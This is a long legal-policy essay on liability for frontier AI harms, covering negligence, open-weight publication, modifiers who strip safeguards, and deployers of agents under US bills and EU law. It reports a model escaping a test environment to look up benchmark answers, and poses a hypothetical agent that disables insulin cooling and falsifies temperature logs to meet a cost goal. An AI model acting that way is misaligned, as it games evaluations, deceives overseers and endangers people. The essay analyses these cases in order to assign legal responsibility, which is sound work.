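The Future of Life Institute's product bill is less clear about internal use. It defines a deployer to include anyone who uses a frontier model for their own purposes, and makes deployers liable for defective models. That seems to cover D when M disables the hospital network during a test. But the bill otherwise relies on the state's existing product law, and D would argue that this law still requires a sale. A legislature that wanted to cover internal use should say that no sale is necessary.

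### Negligence at every stage

Negligence does not require a sale or a covered activity. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause physical harm, so a jury can consider whether D was careless in storing, lending, testing or publishing M. Ramakrishnan concludes that, unless courts make a large change elsewhere, only negligence applies to all the conduct that product liability misses.

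Liability may not apply equally in every state. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that some courts may find a criminal's misuse of a model unforeseeable, or protect developers on policy grounds, as some courts have protected gun makers.

Victims also have to show what the developer did wrong, which can be difficult when the company holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan would let them rely on the model's behaviour. If M acted much like a person committing an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly fell short of what people could legitimately expect, that alone would entitle the victims to put their case to a jury. He would also let victims recover for some financial and emotional injuries when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

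This resembles the rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. Simons considers that rule a sensible answer to missing evidence for anyone who wants negligence to work properly, but inadequate for someone who thinks strict liability is desirable in its own right. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the families would get a trial, but D could still win by convincing the jury that it had been careful.

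### Whether negligence reaches the decision to build M

Weil's main objection to negligence is that courts applying it rarely question the decision to undertake an activity at all. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he expects courts to check whether a company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system when so little was known about making it safe. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. In those cases, he argues, a court can't name any precaution that the developer should have taken.

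Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law. Releasing a model despite a serious risk of unpredictable behaviour is a choice, and a jury can find it careless. Under California's standard instruction, jurors simply decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Social norms allow a driver to take the longer, prettier road to the shops, although it exposes more pedestrians to danger, but they do not allow a company to release a dangerous model on the grounds that it could not foresee what the model would do. A developer that defended itself in this way would risk punitive damages.

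The precedents he cites are less encouraging for victims. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company is negligent if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This test does apply to the decision to sell, but few frontier models would fail it. M, for example, may be useful to millions of people and still carry some risk of a disaster. He also quotes a judge in the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), who said that nobody should play cricket on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk, but the woman hit by the ball lost that case.

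Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers who had defended a model's dangerous behaviour as impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions. This supports his position less than it first appears to, because under negligence a developer that convinces the jury of its precautions owes nothing, even if its model killed someone. Weil wants to avoid that result.

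The two also disagree about causation. Suppose D carelessly skipped a week of tests. The families would have to show that the missing tests would have prevented the deaths, and Weil thinks the opacity of AI models will often make this impossible.

Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. When a company fails to give a warning, for example, courts may presume that the victim would have followed it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a missing sailor whom the crew had last seen more than five hours earlier. The court awarded full damages without proof that a search would have saved him. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger on this point, since courts could easily extend the same leniency to cases of missing safety tests.

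Weil has the stronger position when the developer was careful. In the hospital case, a judge might not let the jury consider whether D should have run the test. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that courts sometimes dismiss such claims because they doubt their own competence or defer to social norms and the other branches of government. Strict liability would spare the families this uncertainty.

### Both a product and an activity

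The same thing can be both a product and part of a dangerous activity, depending on who is handling it. A factory sells dynamite as a product, and a contractor uses it for blasting, which is a dangerous activity. If a faulty detonator fires too early, an injured passer-by could sue the contractor for the blasting and the manufacturer for the detonator.

A developer that hosts its own model is in both positions. The families in the water utility case could therefore claim that D carried on a dangerous activity by running M, that M's safeguards were defective, and that D was negligent in not checking who its customer was. They would not have to choose one of these theories at the start, but they would recover their losses only once.

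The two kinds of strict liability also suit different victims. A ChatGPT user such as Adam Raine, like the zoo visitor, came to the activity for his own benefit, so he might have needed a product or negligence claim anyway. Weil notes that dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor, while outsiders can't pressure the company that way. This is a good reason to let outsiders recover without proving a defect.

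A state could adopt both of the Future of Life Institute's bills, since each preserves victims' other claims. If M killed one person, the family would have to prove a defect under the product bill, but if it killed 120, D would be liable under the ARCH Act whether or not M was defective. The product bill covers developers of sufficiently dangerous models regardless of training compute, so it would apply to some companies that the ARCH Act does not. N's developer, for example, could be liable under it if N was defective.

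## Publishing model weights

If D gives M away for free, product liability may not apply, because D hasn't sold anything. A state could avoid that problem by applying strict liability to the publication of a model's weights. Once D posted M online, it would be strictly liable for harm that any copy later caused.

Publication is easy to identify because it is a single decision that one company makes on a known date. It is also permanent. If D learns a week after launching an API that M is helping people attack water systems, D can retrain M or shut it off. Once the weights are published, D can still warn the utilities, but it can't change or delete the copies people have downloaded.

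Developers often learn what a model can do only after outsiders have it. Ramakrishnan explains that a little further training or extra software can make a model much better at a task, so tests before release may underestimate the danger. Researchers are trying to build refusals that people who hold the weights can't remove, but he reports that they haven't succeeded and may never succeed.

Publication also makes accidents harder to correct. In August 2026, Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, came under scrutiny because its open-weight model Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could train later models not to do this but could not change the copies people had already downloaded.

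A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over how the model is used. This also weakens the case against the developer under existing law, because courts rarely hold mere suppliers of dangerous things strictly liable. Publication is arguably more dangerous than a sale, since a dynamite seller can turn away a suspicious customer or stop supplying him after an explosion, and a developer can do neither once the weights are public. Yet a court that followed the precedents on sellers would probably treat this developer more leniently than one that kept its model on its own computers. A legislature that disagreed would have to name publication in the statute.

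### How much danger a new open model adds

In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, and said it planned to publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want the model to extend what freely available models could do.

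On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without those cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released model solved 81 percent. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate. But the earlier Kimi K3 solved only 33.3 percent, so Moonshot still gave the public a much better hacking tool than its last one.

Moonshot could say in its defence that an equally good tool was already available. Moonshot itself reported that V4.1-Flash, an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Researchers call the danger a release adds, beyond what existing alternatives already pose, its marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search, and found only weak evidence of added risk for several kinds of misuse.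 They expected this to change as models and defences improved, and their survey is now too old to be of much use in judging Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The added risk also depends on the task. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) released an open-weight model, Ergo, with a table of test results. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 percent and Anthropic's closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 75.2. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 70.2, Kimi 35.7 and Ergo 21.3. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, the public would gain little new ability on the coding test but a great deal on the scientific one.

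The claim that a release added little risk beyond existing models (low marginal risk) would be a poor defence in court. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one unless someone first sets a tolerable level. If DeepSeek's release excused Moonshot's, and Moonshot's then excused DeepSeek's next one, open models could become steadily more dangerous without any developer paying damages. A legislature could reasonably exempt models that are clearly weaker than those anyone can already download, but it should not exempt a model because others are equally dangerous.

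### What strict liability might cost

Open weights allow outside safety research on a model's inner workings, and they also help with privacy. Amazon reports that customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. A hospital could analyse patient records this way without sending them to an AI company, and a water utility could search its software for flaws without revealing those flaws to anyone. Moonshot's cuts presumably made Kimi less useful to utilities as well as attackers.

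The effect on competition is less certain. Ramakrishnan notes that open models might weaken the dominance of a few large companies, but the *International AI Safety Report* calls the lack of evidence on this question a key gap.

Strict liability threatens these benefits more when a model is free. A company that sells access can raise its prices to cover the cost of accidents, but D earns nothing from the researchers, the hospital or the utility.

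AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that restrictive proposals would discourage open development of the most capable models. Its examples include bills in Congress that would make it a crime to upload or even download some models, and attempts in several states to make developers liable for misuse or modification. Strict liability is much milder than a criminal ban, since D may publish any model and pays only if harm follows. The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends protecting open-source developers from liability to a degree that depends on the risk. The ARCH Act already does something similar by covering only catastrophes and only developers that have passed its compute threshold, and by exempting accredited universities. A laboratory that publishes a small model for other researchers would not be liable under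 it.

### Section 5(d) of the ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute wrote a separate clause for open releases. Under section 5(d), a frontier developer that releases a model's weights is strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" that any deployment of the model, or any model derived from it, causes within five years of the release.

The general rule in section 5(b) has neither of these limits, since it covers all catastrophic harm from a frontier model, foreseeable or not, and sets no final date. Suppose M helps someone attack a water utility six years after its launch. If D had kept M behind an API, section 5(b) would make D liable. If D had published the weights, it would argue that section 5(d) had ended its liability a year earlier. The Act would then treat D more leniently for publishing the weights, which it can't undo, than for keeping M behind an API.

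D would have a respectable argument. Courts often let a specific clause override a general one, and they avoid interpretations that leave a clause with no effect. If section 5(b) already covered every harm from a published model, the two limits in section 5(d) would have no effect.

The victims would reply that section 5(d) doesn't contain the word "only". They could argue that it adds a ground of liability for disasters caused by someone else's modified version. But section 5(c) of the Act already covers those disasters by making each frontier developer in the "chain of development" liable for the whole loss. That chain includes the developer of any base model and any developer whose published weights made the harmful deployment possible.

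The victims have a better argument. The Act excludes from that chain anyone whose contribution was so remote that no reasonable jury could call it a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability. D would say that a modifier's changes and a criminal's attack had made its own contribution remote. Section 5(d) contains no such exception. A court could therefore read it to mean that D can't plead remoteness if the harm was foreseeable and happened within the five-year period. For later harm, the general rule would apply, including its exception. This interpretation gives both clauses a purpose and doesn't reward publication, but the bill's wording doesn't require it, and a court could easily side with D.

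D's reading would also create a loophole. Many developers both publish a model and sell access to it. Since section 5(d) refers to "any deployment" of what the developer released, D could argue that the limits also apply to its own API. Publishing the weights would then reduce D's liability for a service it still controlled. A court would probably reject this argument, but the drafters could easily have prevented it.

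There are good reasons for some time limit. D can't recall the copies, an insurer would struggle to price a risk that never ends, and an old model adds less danger once better ones are public. But these don't justify treating an open release more leniently than a closed one, so a legislature should either delete both limits or apply them to every claim under the Act. The foreseeability limit would seldom help D when criminals misuse a model, because developers know that people remove safeguards, and a developer that cuts hacking material from its training data has foreseen hacking.

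The Act doesn't define "releases" either. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes openness as a spectrum. D might, for example, give the weights to fifty licensed customers without posting them online. A sensible test of release would be whether D could still recover or disable every copy.

### Proving which model the attacker used

When a customer uses D's API to attack a water utility, D can record the customer's prompts and M's outputs. D receives no such records when an attacker runs a downloaded copy. Victims may then never learn whether the attacker used M, Kimi or something else, and they will lose their case against D if they can't prove it was M.

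Ramakrishnan argues that this gives developers a perverse reason to publish. Suppose that hosting M would cause $100 million of expected harm, and victims could prove M's involvement 80 percent of the time. Publishing M would cause $200 million of expected harm, but victims could prove its involvement only 20 percent of the time.

- **Under strict liability**, D expects to pay $80 million if it hosts M and $40 million if it publishes.
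- **Under negligence**, D expects to pay nothing if it hosts M carefully, and $40 million if it publishes and juries consider that careless.

Strict liability would lead D to publish the weights, although publishing does twice the harm of hosting, while negligence would lead it to host. This is a serious objection, but it assumes that juries would find publishing careless. D could point out that Amazon, Moonshot and DeepSeek all publish weights. If juries accepted the practice as reasonable, D would owe nothing under negligence whether it published or hosted, so negligence would give it no reason to prefer hosting.

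The problem is probably smaller for catastrophes than for ordinary crimes. After an attack that kills 120 people, the police will try hard to find the attacker's computers, which may contain the model and a record of its use. If nobody identifies the attacker, the victims' families will need a legal rule that helps them.

Courts have sometimes provided such help. Ramakrishnan cites *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about injuries from DES, a drug that the victims' mothers had taken during pregnancy. The victims couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so California's supreme court let them recover from manufacturers according to market share. That solution would work badly for AI because the pills were essentially identical, whereas models differ greatly in what they can do, and nobody knows how many copies of each are in use.

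A legislature could instead presume that M contributed to an attack if the victims show that the attacker had a copy of M and that M was capable of the task. D could rebut this by showing that the attacker used another model. In the example above, hosting would become cheaper for D only if the presumption raised the victims' chance of proving that M contributed from 20 percent to more than 40 percent.

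### Free models and the European exclusion

D might also say that it gave M away for the public good and that the law shouldn't punish a gift. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects this defence. He traces the belief that open-source developers deserve special treatment back to charitable immunity, a discredited theory under which charities did not have to pay for the harm they caused. He accepts that publishing a model can be generous and very useful, but thinks the donor must still take due care. He argues for negligence liability and does not claim that publication is abnormally dangerous.

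*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025), an earlier article on ordinary software, compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under the common law, the charitable nature of a gift doesn't affect who is liable, although legislatures have given donors limited protection. The comparison works well for a faulty model, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide. It works less well for M's hacking skill, because M is doing what D trained it to do, whereas tainted food is defective.

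Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also favours the same standards for open and proprietary models, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research. Both authors' reasoning counts against the leniency that section 5(d) may create, but it gives a court little reason to impose strict liability on D merely because M is open.

The European Union is more lenient toward those who give software away, since its Product Liability Directive excludes non-commercial open-source software. Recital 14, which Choi quotes as an example of the conventional view, says the exclusion is meant to avoid hampering innovation or research. It adds that such software does not count as placed on the market.

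This exclusion depends on the developer's motive, although a copy of M is equally dangerous whether D published it for profit or for the good of science. It would probably not protect Moonshot, which sells access to the same model through its own API, or Amazon, which promotes Ergo to businesses. It could protect a non-profit that published an equally capable model, but few non-profits can afford to train one, so the gap in liability is small for now.

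### Developers in other countries

The ARCH Act applies if the harm occurs in the state, or if anyone there could obtain or use the model. Its wording covers Moonshot. But the US Constitution limits a state court's power over foreign companies, and the victims would have to show that Moonshot had enough connection with the state. Paying customers there would help, but publishing weights that anyone in the world could download might not be enough. Even if the victims won, they could collect little unless Moonshot had assets in the United States or a Chinese court enforced the judgment.

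Victims could not use the Act to sue an American company that distributed or hosted Kimi, because it exempts both activities. They would have only whatever claims other law allows. Ramakrishnan quotes a California product liability decision that lists reasons for holding companies in a supply chain strictly liable, one of which is that a company may be the only one the victim can reasonably reach. On the same reasoning, a legislature could make any business that commercially distributes a foreign frontier model answer for the developer's liability, unless the developer has bought insurance that American victims can claim on. Hobbyists who share copies should remain exempt.

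Without such a rule, strict liability would make it more expensive for Amazon to publish models but would hardly affect Moonshot. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public tests in Amazon's table, so American users would have a good substitute. Ramakrishnan mentions the argument that widely used American open models help the United States set global norms for AI, though he notes that they can also strengthen its adversaries. If a state drove American developers to stop publishing weights, the United States might lose that influence and still face the same attacks, and the victims might have nobody to sue.

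### The modified model

In the third hypothetical case, D publishes M's weights, F removes the safeguards, and a criminal uses F's version in an attack that kills 120 people. A court applying the common law would probably not hold D strictly liable, because D wasn't running M and had no control over F's copy.

The families would have to sue D for negligence. They could argue that a careful company would have kept M behind an API, or at least removed the dangerous skill first, as Moonshot partly did. D would blame the criminal, but under section 449 of the Second Restatement, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent because it made such a crime likely. D might still win by persuading the jury that the benefits of publication justified the risk.

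A statute should make D strictly liable here. F removed M's refusals, but M was able to carry out the attack because of how D had trained it, and D knew when it published the weights that somebody would remove the refusals. D chose to give up the means of stopping the attack, and the victims had no part in that choice. Under the ARCH Act, D would be liable if the attack came within five years of publication, however a court reconciled sections 5(b) and 5(d). The case against D would be much weaker if M had been poor at hacking until F trained it to attack water systems.

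## Companies and individuals who modify a released model

D trained M to refuse the criminal's request, and F removed the refusals. If D has to pay for the 120 deaths, F presumably should too, but F would owe nothing under the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act.

People modify models for different reasons. A university may train M to recognise rare diseases. Someone else may add a dangerous skill, such as attacking the control systems of water plants. F only removed the refusals that kept criminals from using M's existing skills. In each case, the law must specify whether the modifier is strictly liable and whether the change relieves D of liability.

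Some people in the industry would always exempt the base model's developer from liability. Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who argued in 2024 that liability should attach to specific implementations of a technology and not to base models. Ramakrishnan considers a complete exemption for base developers indefensible, but he thinks holding them strictly liable for whatever modifiers do would go much too far.

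### Adapting a model to a task

In Ramakrishnan's example, a university carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, and the model misdiagnoses a patient. He would hold the university liable for negligence. Unless the developer had some reason to expect carelessness, he would not hold it liable, and he doubts that any court would. A developer that had to pay for such mistakes might stop supplying universities. It would also struggle to get insurance, because people can modify a general-purpose model in more ways than its developer can foresee.

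Courts have protected the makers of sound parts for similar reasons. In the 1960s, Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an American aircraft carrier, where he breathed asbestos dust. He died of mesothelioma about forty years later, and his family sued two companies that had made valves and pumps for the ship. The asbestos he breathed came from insulation and replacement seals made by other companies. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the Supreme Court of California held that the two companies were not liable under strict liability or negligence, even if they could have foreseen that the Navy would use asbestos with their equipment. The court also described the component-parts rule, under which the maker of a part is not liable for injuries from the finished product unless the part itself was defective and caused harm.

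If M was sound and the university introduced the fault, D is in much the same position as the valve maker, and a strict liability statute should leave the patient to sue the university rather than D.

### Adding a dangerous skill or removing safeguards

The Supreme Court of California allowed two exceptions. A manufacturer can be liable if its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if it took a substantial part in creating the harmful combination. The two companies had supplied none of the asbestos that O'Neil breathed, whereas D gave M the hacking skill that made the attack in the third hypothetical case possible. D would reply that M was sound when D published it, because M refused to help with such attacks. That reply is weak if D knew how easily anyone could remove the refusals.

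Suppose instead that D's training gave M little information about water plants, and another modifier, G, then trained it to attack them. G supplied the dangerous skill, so D has a much better claim to the valve maker's protection. But a model that already programs well is easier to train for such attacks, and D's training may still account for most of M's ability to carry them out.

At common law, F would probably not be strictly liable. F supplied the altered model but did not use it in the attack, and courts rarely treat a supplier as carrying on the dangerous activity. The families would have a strong negligence claim, since giving strangers a hacking model with its refusals removed makes a crime more likely. But they may collect very little if F is one person working at home.

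A statute should make F strictly liable for supplying or using the altered model, but not for altering it. Security researchers remove refusals to find out what a model can do, and a copy that stays on their own computers endangers few people. D should remain liable as well, because usually only D could pay 120 families.

### How the ARCH Act divides the cost

The ARCH Act deals with modified models through its "chain of development". The chain consists of the frontier developers whose work on a model, or on any earlier model it came from, contributed to the abilities or configuration that caused the harm. It includes the base model's developer, any developer that released the weights, and any that carried out "material fine-tuning", reinforcement learning or other improvements.

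Everyone in the chain is jointly and severally liable, so victims can collect their whole loss from any one of them. The developer that pays can then claim contribution, which requires each of the others to reimburse it for their share.

Suppose E, another frontier developer, fine-tuned M before the attack. The damages are $1.2 billion, and a court attributes 70 percent of them to D and 30 percent to E. The families can collect the full $1.2 billion from D, and D can then claim $360 million from E. If E is bankrupt, D bears E's share too.

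The Act lists three factors for dividing the cost:

- how far each developer's contribution to the model's abilities was a proximate cause of the harm;
- how far each contributed to the configuration in which the harm occurred;
- how close each developer's actions were to the harm, in time and in function.

If E had removed M's refusals, the first of these factors would count mainly against D, which taught M to hack, and the other two mainly against E. The Act does not rank the factors, so two courts could divide the same loss very differently. It also does not list carelessness as a factor, so it is unclear whether E would owe more for having ignored D's warnings.

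### The gap for small modifiers

Only frontier developers can be in the chain. To be one, a company must have carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations and must also develop, maintain or control a frontier model. Suppose F removed M's refusals by fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens. M has 10¹² parameters, so the usual formula gives:

6 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is less than a millionth of the threshold. F is therefore outside the chain, and section 6(a) exempts everyone outside it from liability under the Act. A company that had once trained its own large model would be strictly liable for all 120 deaths if it made the same change to M.

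The families could still sue F for negligence. But the Act gives D a right to contribution only from "other responsible developers", so D would have to rely on the state's general law to recover anything from F.

D can't solve this problem by contract, because the Act bans passing liability under it to other firms. That ban would void even a university's promise to pay for deaths caused by its own careless fine-tuning. If such fine-tuning killed 100 patients within a year, a court might hold D, as the developer of the base model, liable for all the deaths, while the university would be exempt. This makes Ramakrishnan's worry about supplying universities much more serious. The Act should at least let D recover from a modifier who was at fault.

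The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill mostly avoids the gap because its definition of a frontier developer uses "or" where the ARCH Act uses "and". Anyone who controls a frontier model is a frontier developer under the bill, however much computing power they have used. If F's version of M was defective, F would be liable as a manufacturer alongside D.

Under the product bill, D avoids liability only if it proves that there was a "substantial alteration". The alteration must have changed the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way that D could not reasonably have foreseen, and it must have proximately caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not qualify, and neither does a change that D should have known the release would make possible. D would therefore remain liable after F removed the refusals, but it might avoid liability if G had given M a wholly unexpected skill.

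Copying that "or" into the ARCH Act would extend strict liability too far. A small firm that fine-tuned M for an ordinary purpose would be strictly liable for the whole loss if its version then contributed to a catastrophe. It would be better to add to the chain only those who knowingly remove a frontier model's safeguards or give it a dangerous skill, and who then supply or use the result.

### The European tests

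Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on a developer's duties, if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. For M, a third is 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which F would reach by training it on about 6.7 trillion tokens. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

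If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most powerful models. A modifier who doesn't know M's compute would therefore reach the threshold with a twelfth of the computing. The guidelines are less definite about whether D or a customer who fine-tunes M through D's API counts as the modifier. The answer depends on the case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. That factor favours keeping D liable, since D can withdraw the modified version.

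The European Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a powerful model's risks in ways that its original developer could not reasonably foresee. That is a good reason to relieve the original developer of liability after a very large modification, but it does not justify excusing whoever makes a small one.

The EU's rules on defective products, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), pay more attention to risk. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, counts as a manufacturer. If product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

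1. it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee the change;
2. it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect. If the modifier and the original manufacturer are both liable, the victim can collect the whole loss from either.

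The first condition could produce a perverse result. A careful developer would write in its risk assessment that people may remove M's refusals, and F could then argue that it was not a manufacturer because the assessment had foreseen the change. F would also escape by giving the altered model away outside any commercial activity.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that the AI Act supplies the missing threshold, so that anyone who becomes a provider under that Act also becomes a manufacturer under the directive. This reading would make the law simpler, but combined with the one-third test it would exclude F. They therefore propose that a modifier should become a provider either by using more than a third of the original compute or by creating major new risks, which a structured review would identify. Removing refusals by altering the weights would then normally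 make the modifier a provider, however little compute it took.

### Compute compared with change in risk

Four invented modifications of M show how far the two tests can differ. Training M originally took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Modification | Training tokens | Operations | Share of M's compute | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F removes the refusals | 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00005% | Large |
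| A university trains M to diagnose rare diseases | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 0.05% | Small |
| G teaches M to attack water plants | 50 billion | 3 × 10²³ | 0.25% | Large |
| A translation company adds new languages | 8 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Small |

Only the translation company is a provider under the one-third test. A test based on change in risk would instead treat F and G as providers, since they are the two modifiers who made M much more dangerous.

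A compute test is still attractive for regulation, because thousands of companies have to know before they release a modified model whether the rules apply to them, and counting operations is much cheaper than testing for new dangers. Hacker and Holweg accept that such testing would considerably burden smaller firms. In a lawsuit, however, a court examines only one modification, after a disaster has made the expense of testing worthwhile. F also knows without testing that the refusals are gone.

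A firm that makes a model dangerous by accident has a stronger objection to strict liability. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which even minimal fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. If strict liability covered every increase in risk, a company that fine-tuned M to answer billing questions could owe $1.2 billion for an effect it didn't know it had caused. Negligence is a better rule for that company, so the additional liability should be limited to those who knew they were increasing the risk.

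A court would also need to measure how much the model changed. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes comparing the models' abilities or answers directly, or using proxies such as the amount of computing and data. Hacker and Holweg would use direct comparison to divide liability. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier alone would be liable. If the original also produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original's developer would be liable. Both may be liable if both contributed.

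Applied literally, this would relieve D of liability in the third hypothetical case, because the original M refused the criminal's request. Hacker and Holweg recognise, though, that a developer may be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration. A better comparison would use a copy of M with its refusals removed and nothing else changed. If that copy can carry out the attack, the skill came from D, and D should remain liable together with F. If the copy fails and G's version succeeds, G supplied the missing skill. Experts for both sides could run these tests, since the published weights don't change.

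The amount of compute G used would then be useful evidence of how much G had added. If G trained M to attack water plants with 0.25 percent of M's original compute, M was probably close to having the capability already, and D should bear a substantial share of the loss. If G needed 40 percent, D would have a good argument that G should bear all of it.

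## Companies that run autonomous AI agents

Unlike a modifier, a deployer such as O, the logistics firm in the fifth hypothetical case, decides how to use M but doesn't change it. Suppose O stores insulin, which spoils if it gets too warm, and delivers it to pharmacies. In June, O puts M in charge of a warehouse and tells it to cut the energy bill. M turns down the cooling and, to keep deliveries on schedule, writes normal temperatures into the log. It keeps doing both through a hot summer, and the spoiled insulin kills 120 patients.

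O controlled much of what led to this. It set the task, and could have added that the store must never rise above 8°C. It chose M's tools when it connected M to the cooling system and the log. It also set M's permissions, and could have let M read the log but not change it. A manager could have approved every change to the cooling, or checked a thermometer once a week. O also chose the setting, which mattered because the same behaviour would have hurt nobody in a warehouse full of furniture.

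O did not control M's willingness to falsify a record in order to finish a task. That came from D's training.

### Why the deployer might be the right defendant

If running an agent is the dangerous activity, O is the obvious candidate for who "carries on" that activity. D may have supplied M to thousands of firms without knowing that one of them stored insulin. Even if M ran on D's computers, as it does for any API customer, O gave the agent its instructions and could have switched it off without affecting anyone else's.

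O also keeps the money it saves on electricity, and it can take the cheapest precautions. A read-only log, for example, costs almost nothing, but D can hardly require one in a warehouse it has never seen. If only D had to pay for the deaths, O would have less reason to take such precautions.

### The European operator

In October 2020, the European Parliament voted by 626 to 25 to ask the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, for a law on the liability of AI "operators". The Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) compares an operator to a car owner because both control a risk to other people. It adds that the operator is often the first party a victim can identify.

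The Parliament attached a draft law that defines two kinds of operator. A frontend operator benefits from the system's operation and has some control over a risk connected with it. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. O is a frontend operator. D is a backend operator if it hosts M and keeps updating it.

Operators of high-risk systems on an official list would have been strictly liable, except in cases of *force majeure* (an overwhelming outside event). Where a system had several operators, they would have been jointly and severally liable, and would have divided the cost among themselves according to each one's control over the risk.

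D might have escaped this rule, because a backend operator that was also the product's manufacturer fell under product liability law instead. In 2020 it was doubtful whether that law covered software. If it did, the families would have had to prove that M was defective to hold D liable, while O would have been strictly liable. D would then have had the better defence even though, according to the draft, a backend operator may have more control than a frontend one.

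The draft also capped compensation for death and injury at €2 million for each operation of a system, however many people it harmed. If a court had treated the whole summer as one operation, the 120 families would have received about €16,700 each. They would have argued that every spoiled delivery was a separate operation. The draft encouraged governments to set up temporary compensation funds for exceptional disasters.

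If O's agent was not on the high-risk list, a court would have presumed that O was at fault. O could have rebutted this by proving that it chose a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed the updates. A firm that never checked the temperature would have struggled to prove that it monitored the system.

### The fault-based directive and its withdrawal

The European Commission did not adopt the Parliament's plan. Most businesses that answered its consultation considered strict liability disproportionate, according to the Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022). The Commission instead proposed to make fault easier to prove and to reconsider strict liability for operators some years later.

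The directive's liability rules, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, referred to the "user" of an AI system, meaning a company such as O, and not to an operator. For a high-risk system, the families could have established O's fault by showing that O ignored the instructions for using or monitoring M, or gave it irrelevant data. If that fault was reasonably likely to have influenced what M did, the court would have presumed that it had. The families would therefore have had a good case if D's manual told customers to check temperatures independently and O had not done so, but a much weaker one if the manual did not mention temperatures. No article divided the loss between O and D, so national law would have governed that division.

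In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It approved the withdrawal on 16 July (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025).

### Bertolini's single operator

Eight days later, the Parliament published a study it had commissioned from an Italian law professor. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025) recommends uncapped strict liability for high-risk systems but objects to how the 2020 draft handled several operators.

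He points out that in an accident involving an automated car, the manufacturer, the mechanic, the network company and whoever runs a connected road system might all be operators. Making them jointly liable helps only if each is liable in the first place. If operators are liable only for the risks they controlled, a victim who sued only the mechanic would lose if the mechanic's work had nothing to do with the crash, so victims would have to sue every operator. The law could instead make all operators liable regardless of what they controlled, but then each would buy insurance against the same accident, and customers would pay for all of it.

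Bertolini proposes making one operator liable, the party that controls the system and profits by offering goods or services through it. The operator would pay the victim and then sue anyone else responsible. He also offers a second version, which he prefers because it fits the EU's AI Act better. Under it, the provider, who puts the system on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally, would each be strictly liable for their own activity. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so it would not cover the man whose agent bought eggs without asking.

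Under either version O would pay, since it was using M in its business. Bertolini thinks that identifying who was using the system would leave little room for dispute. That is too optimistic when the provider hosts the model. When the insulin spoiled, D was selling a service and O was running a warehouse, and O's lawyers would say that the deaths came from D's activity as much as O's. Bertolini allows that joint liability could be added to protect victims further, and it should be added in a case like this one.

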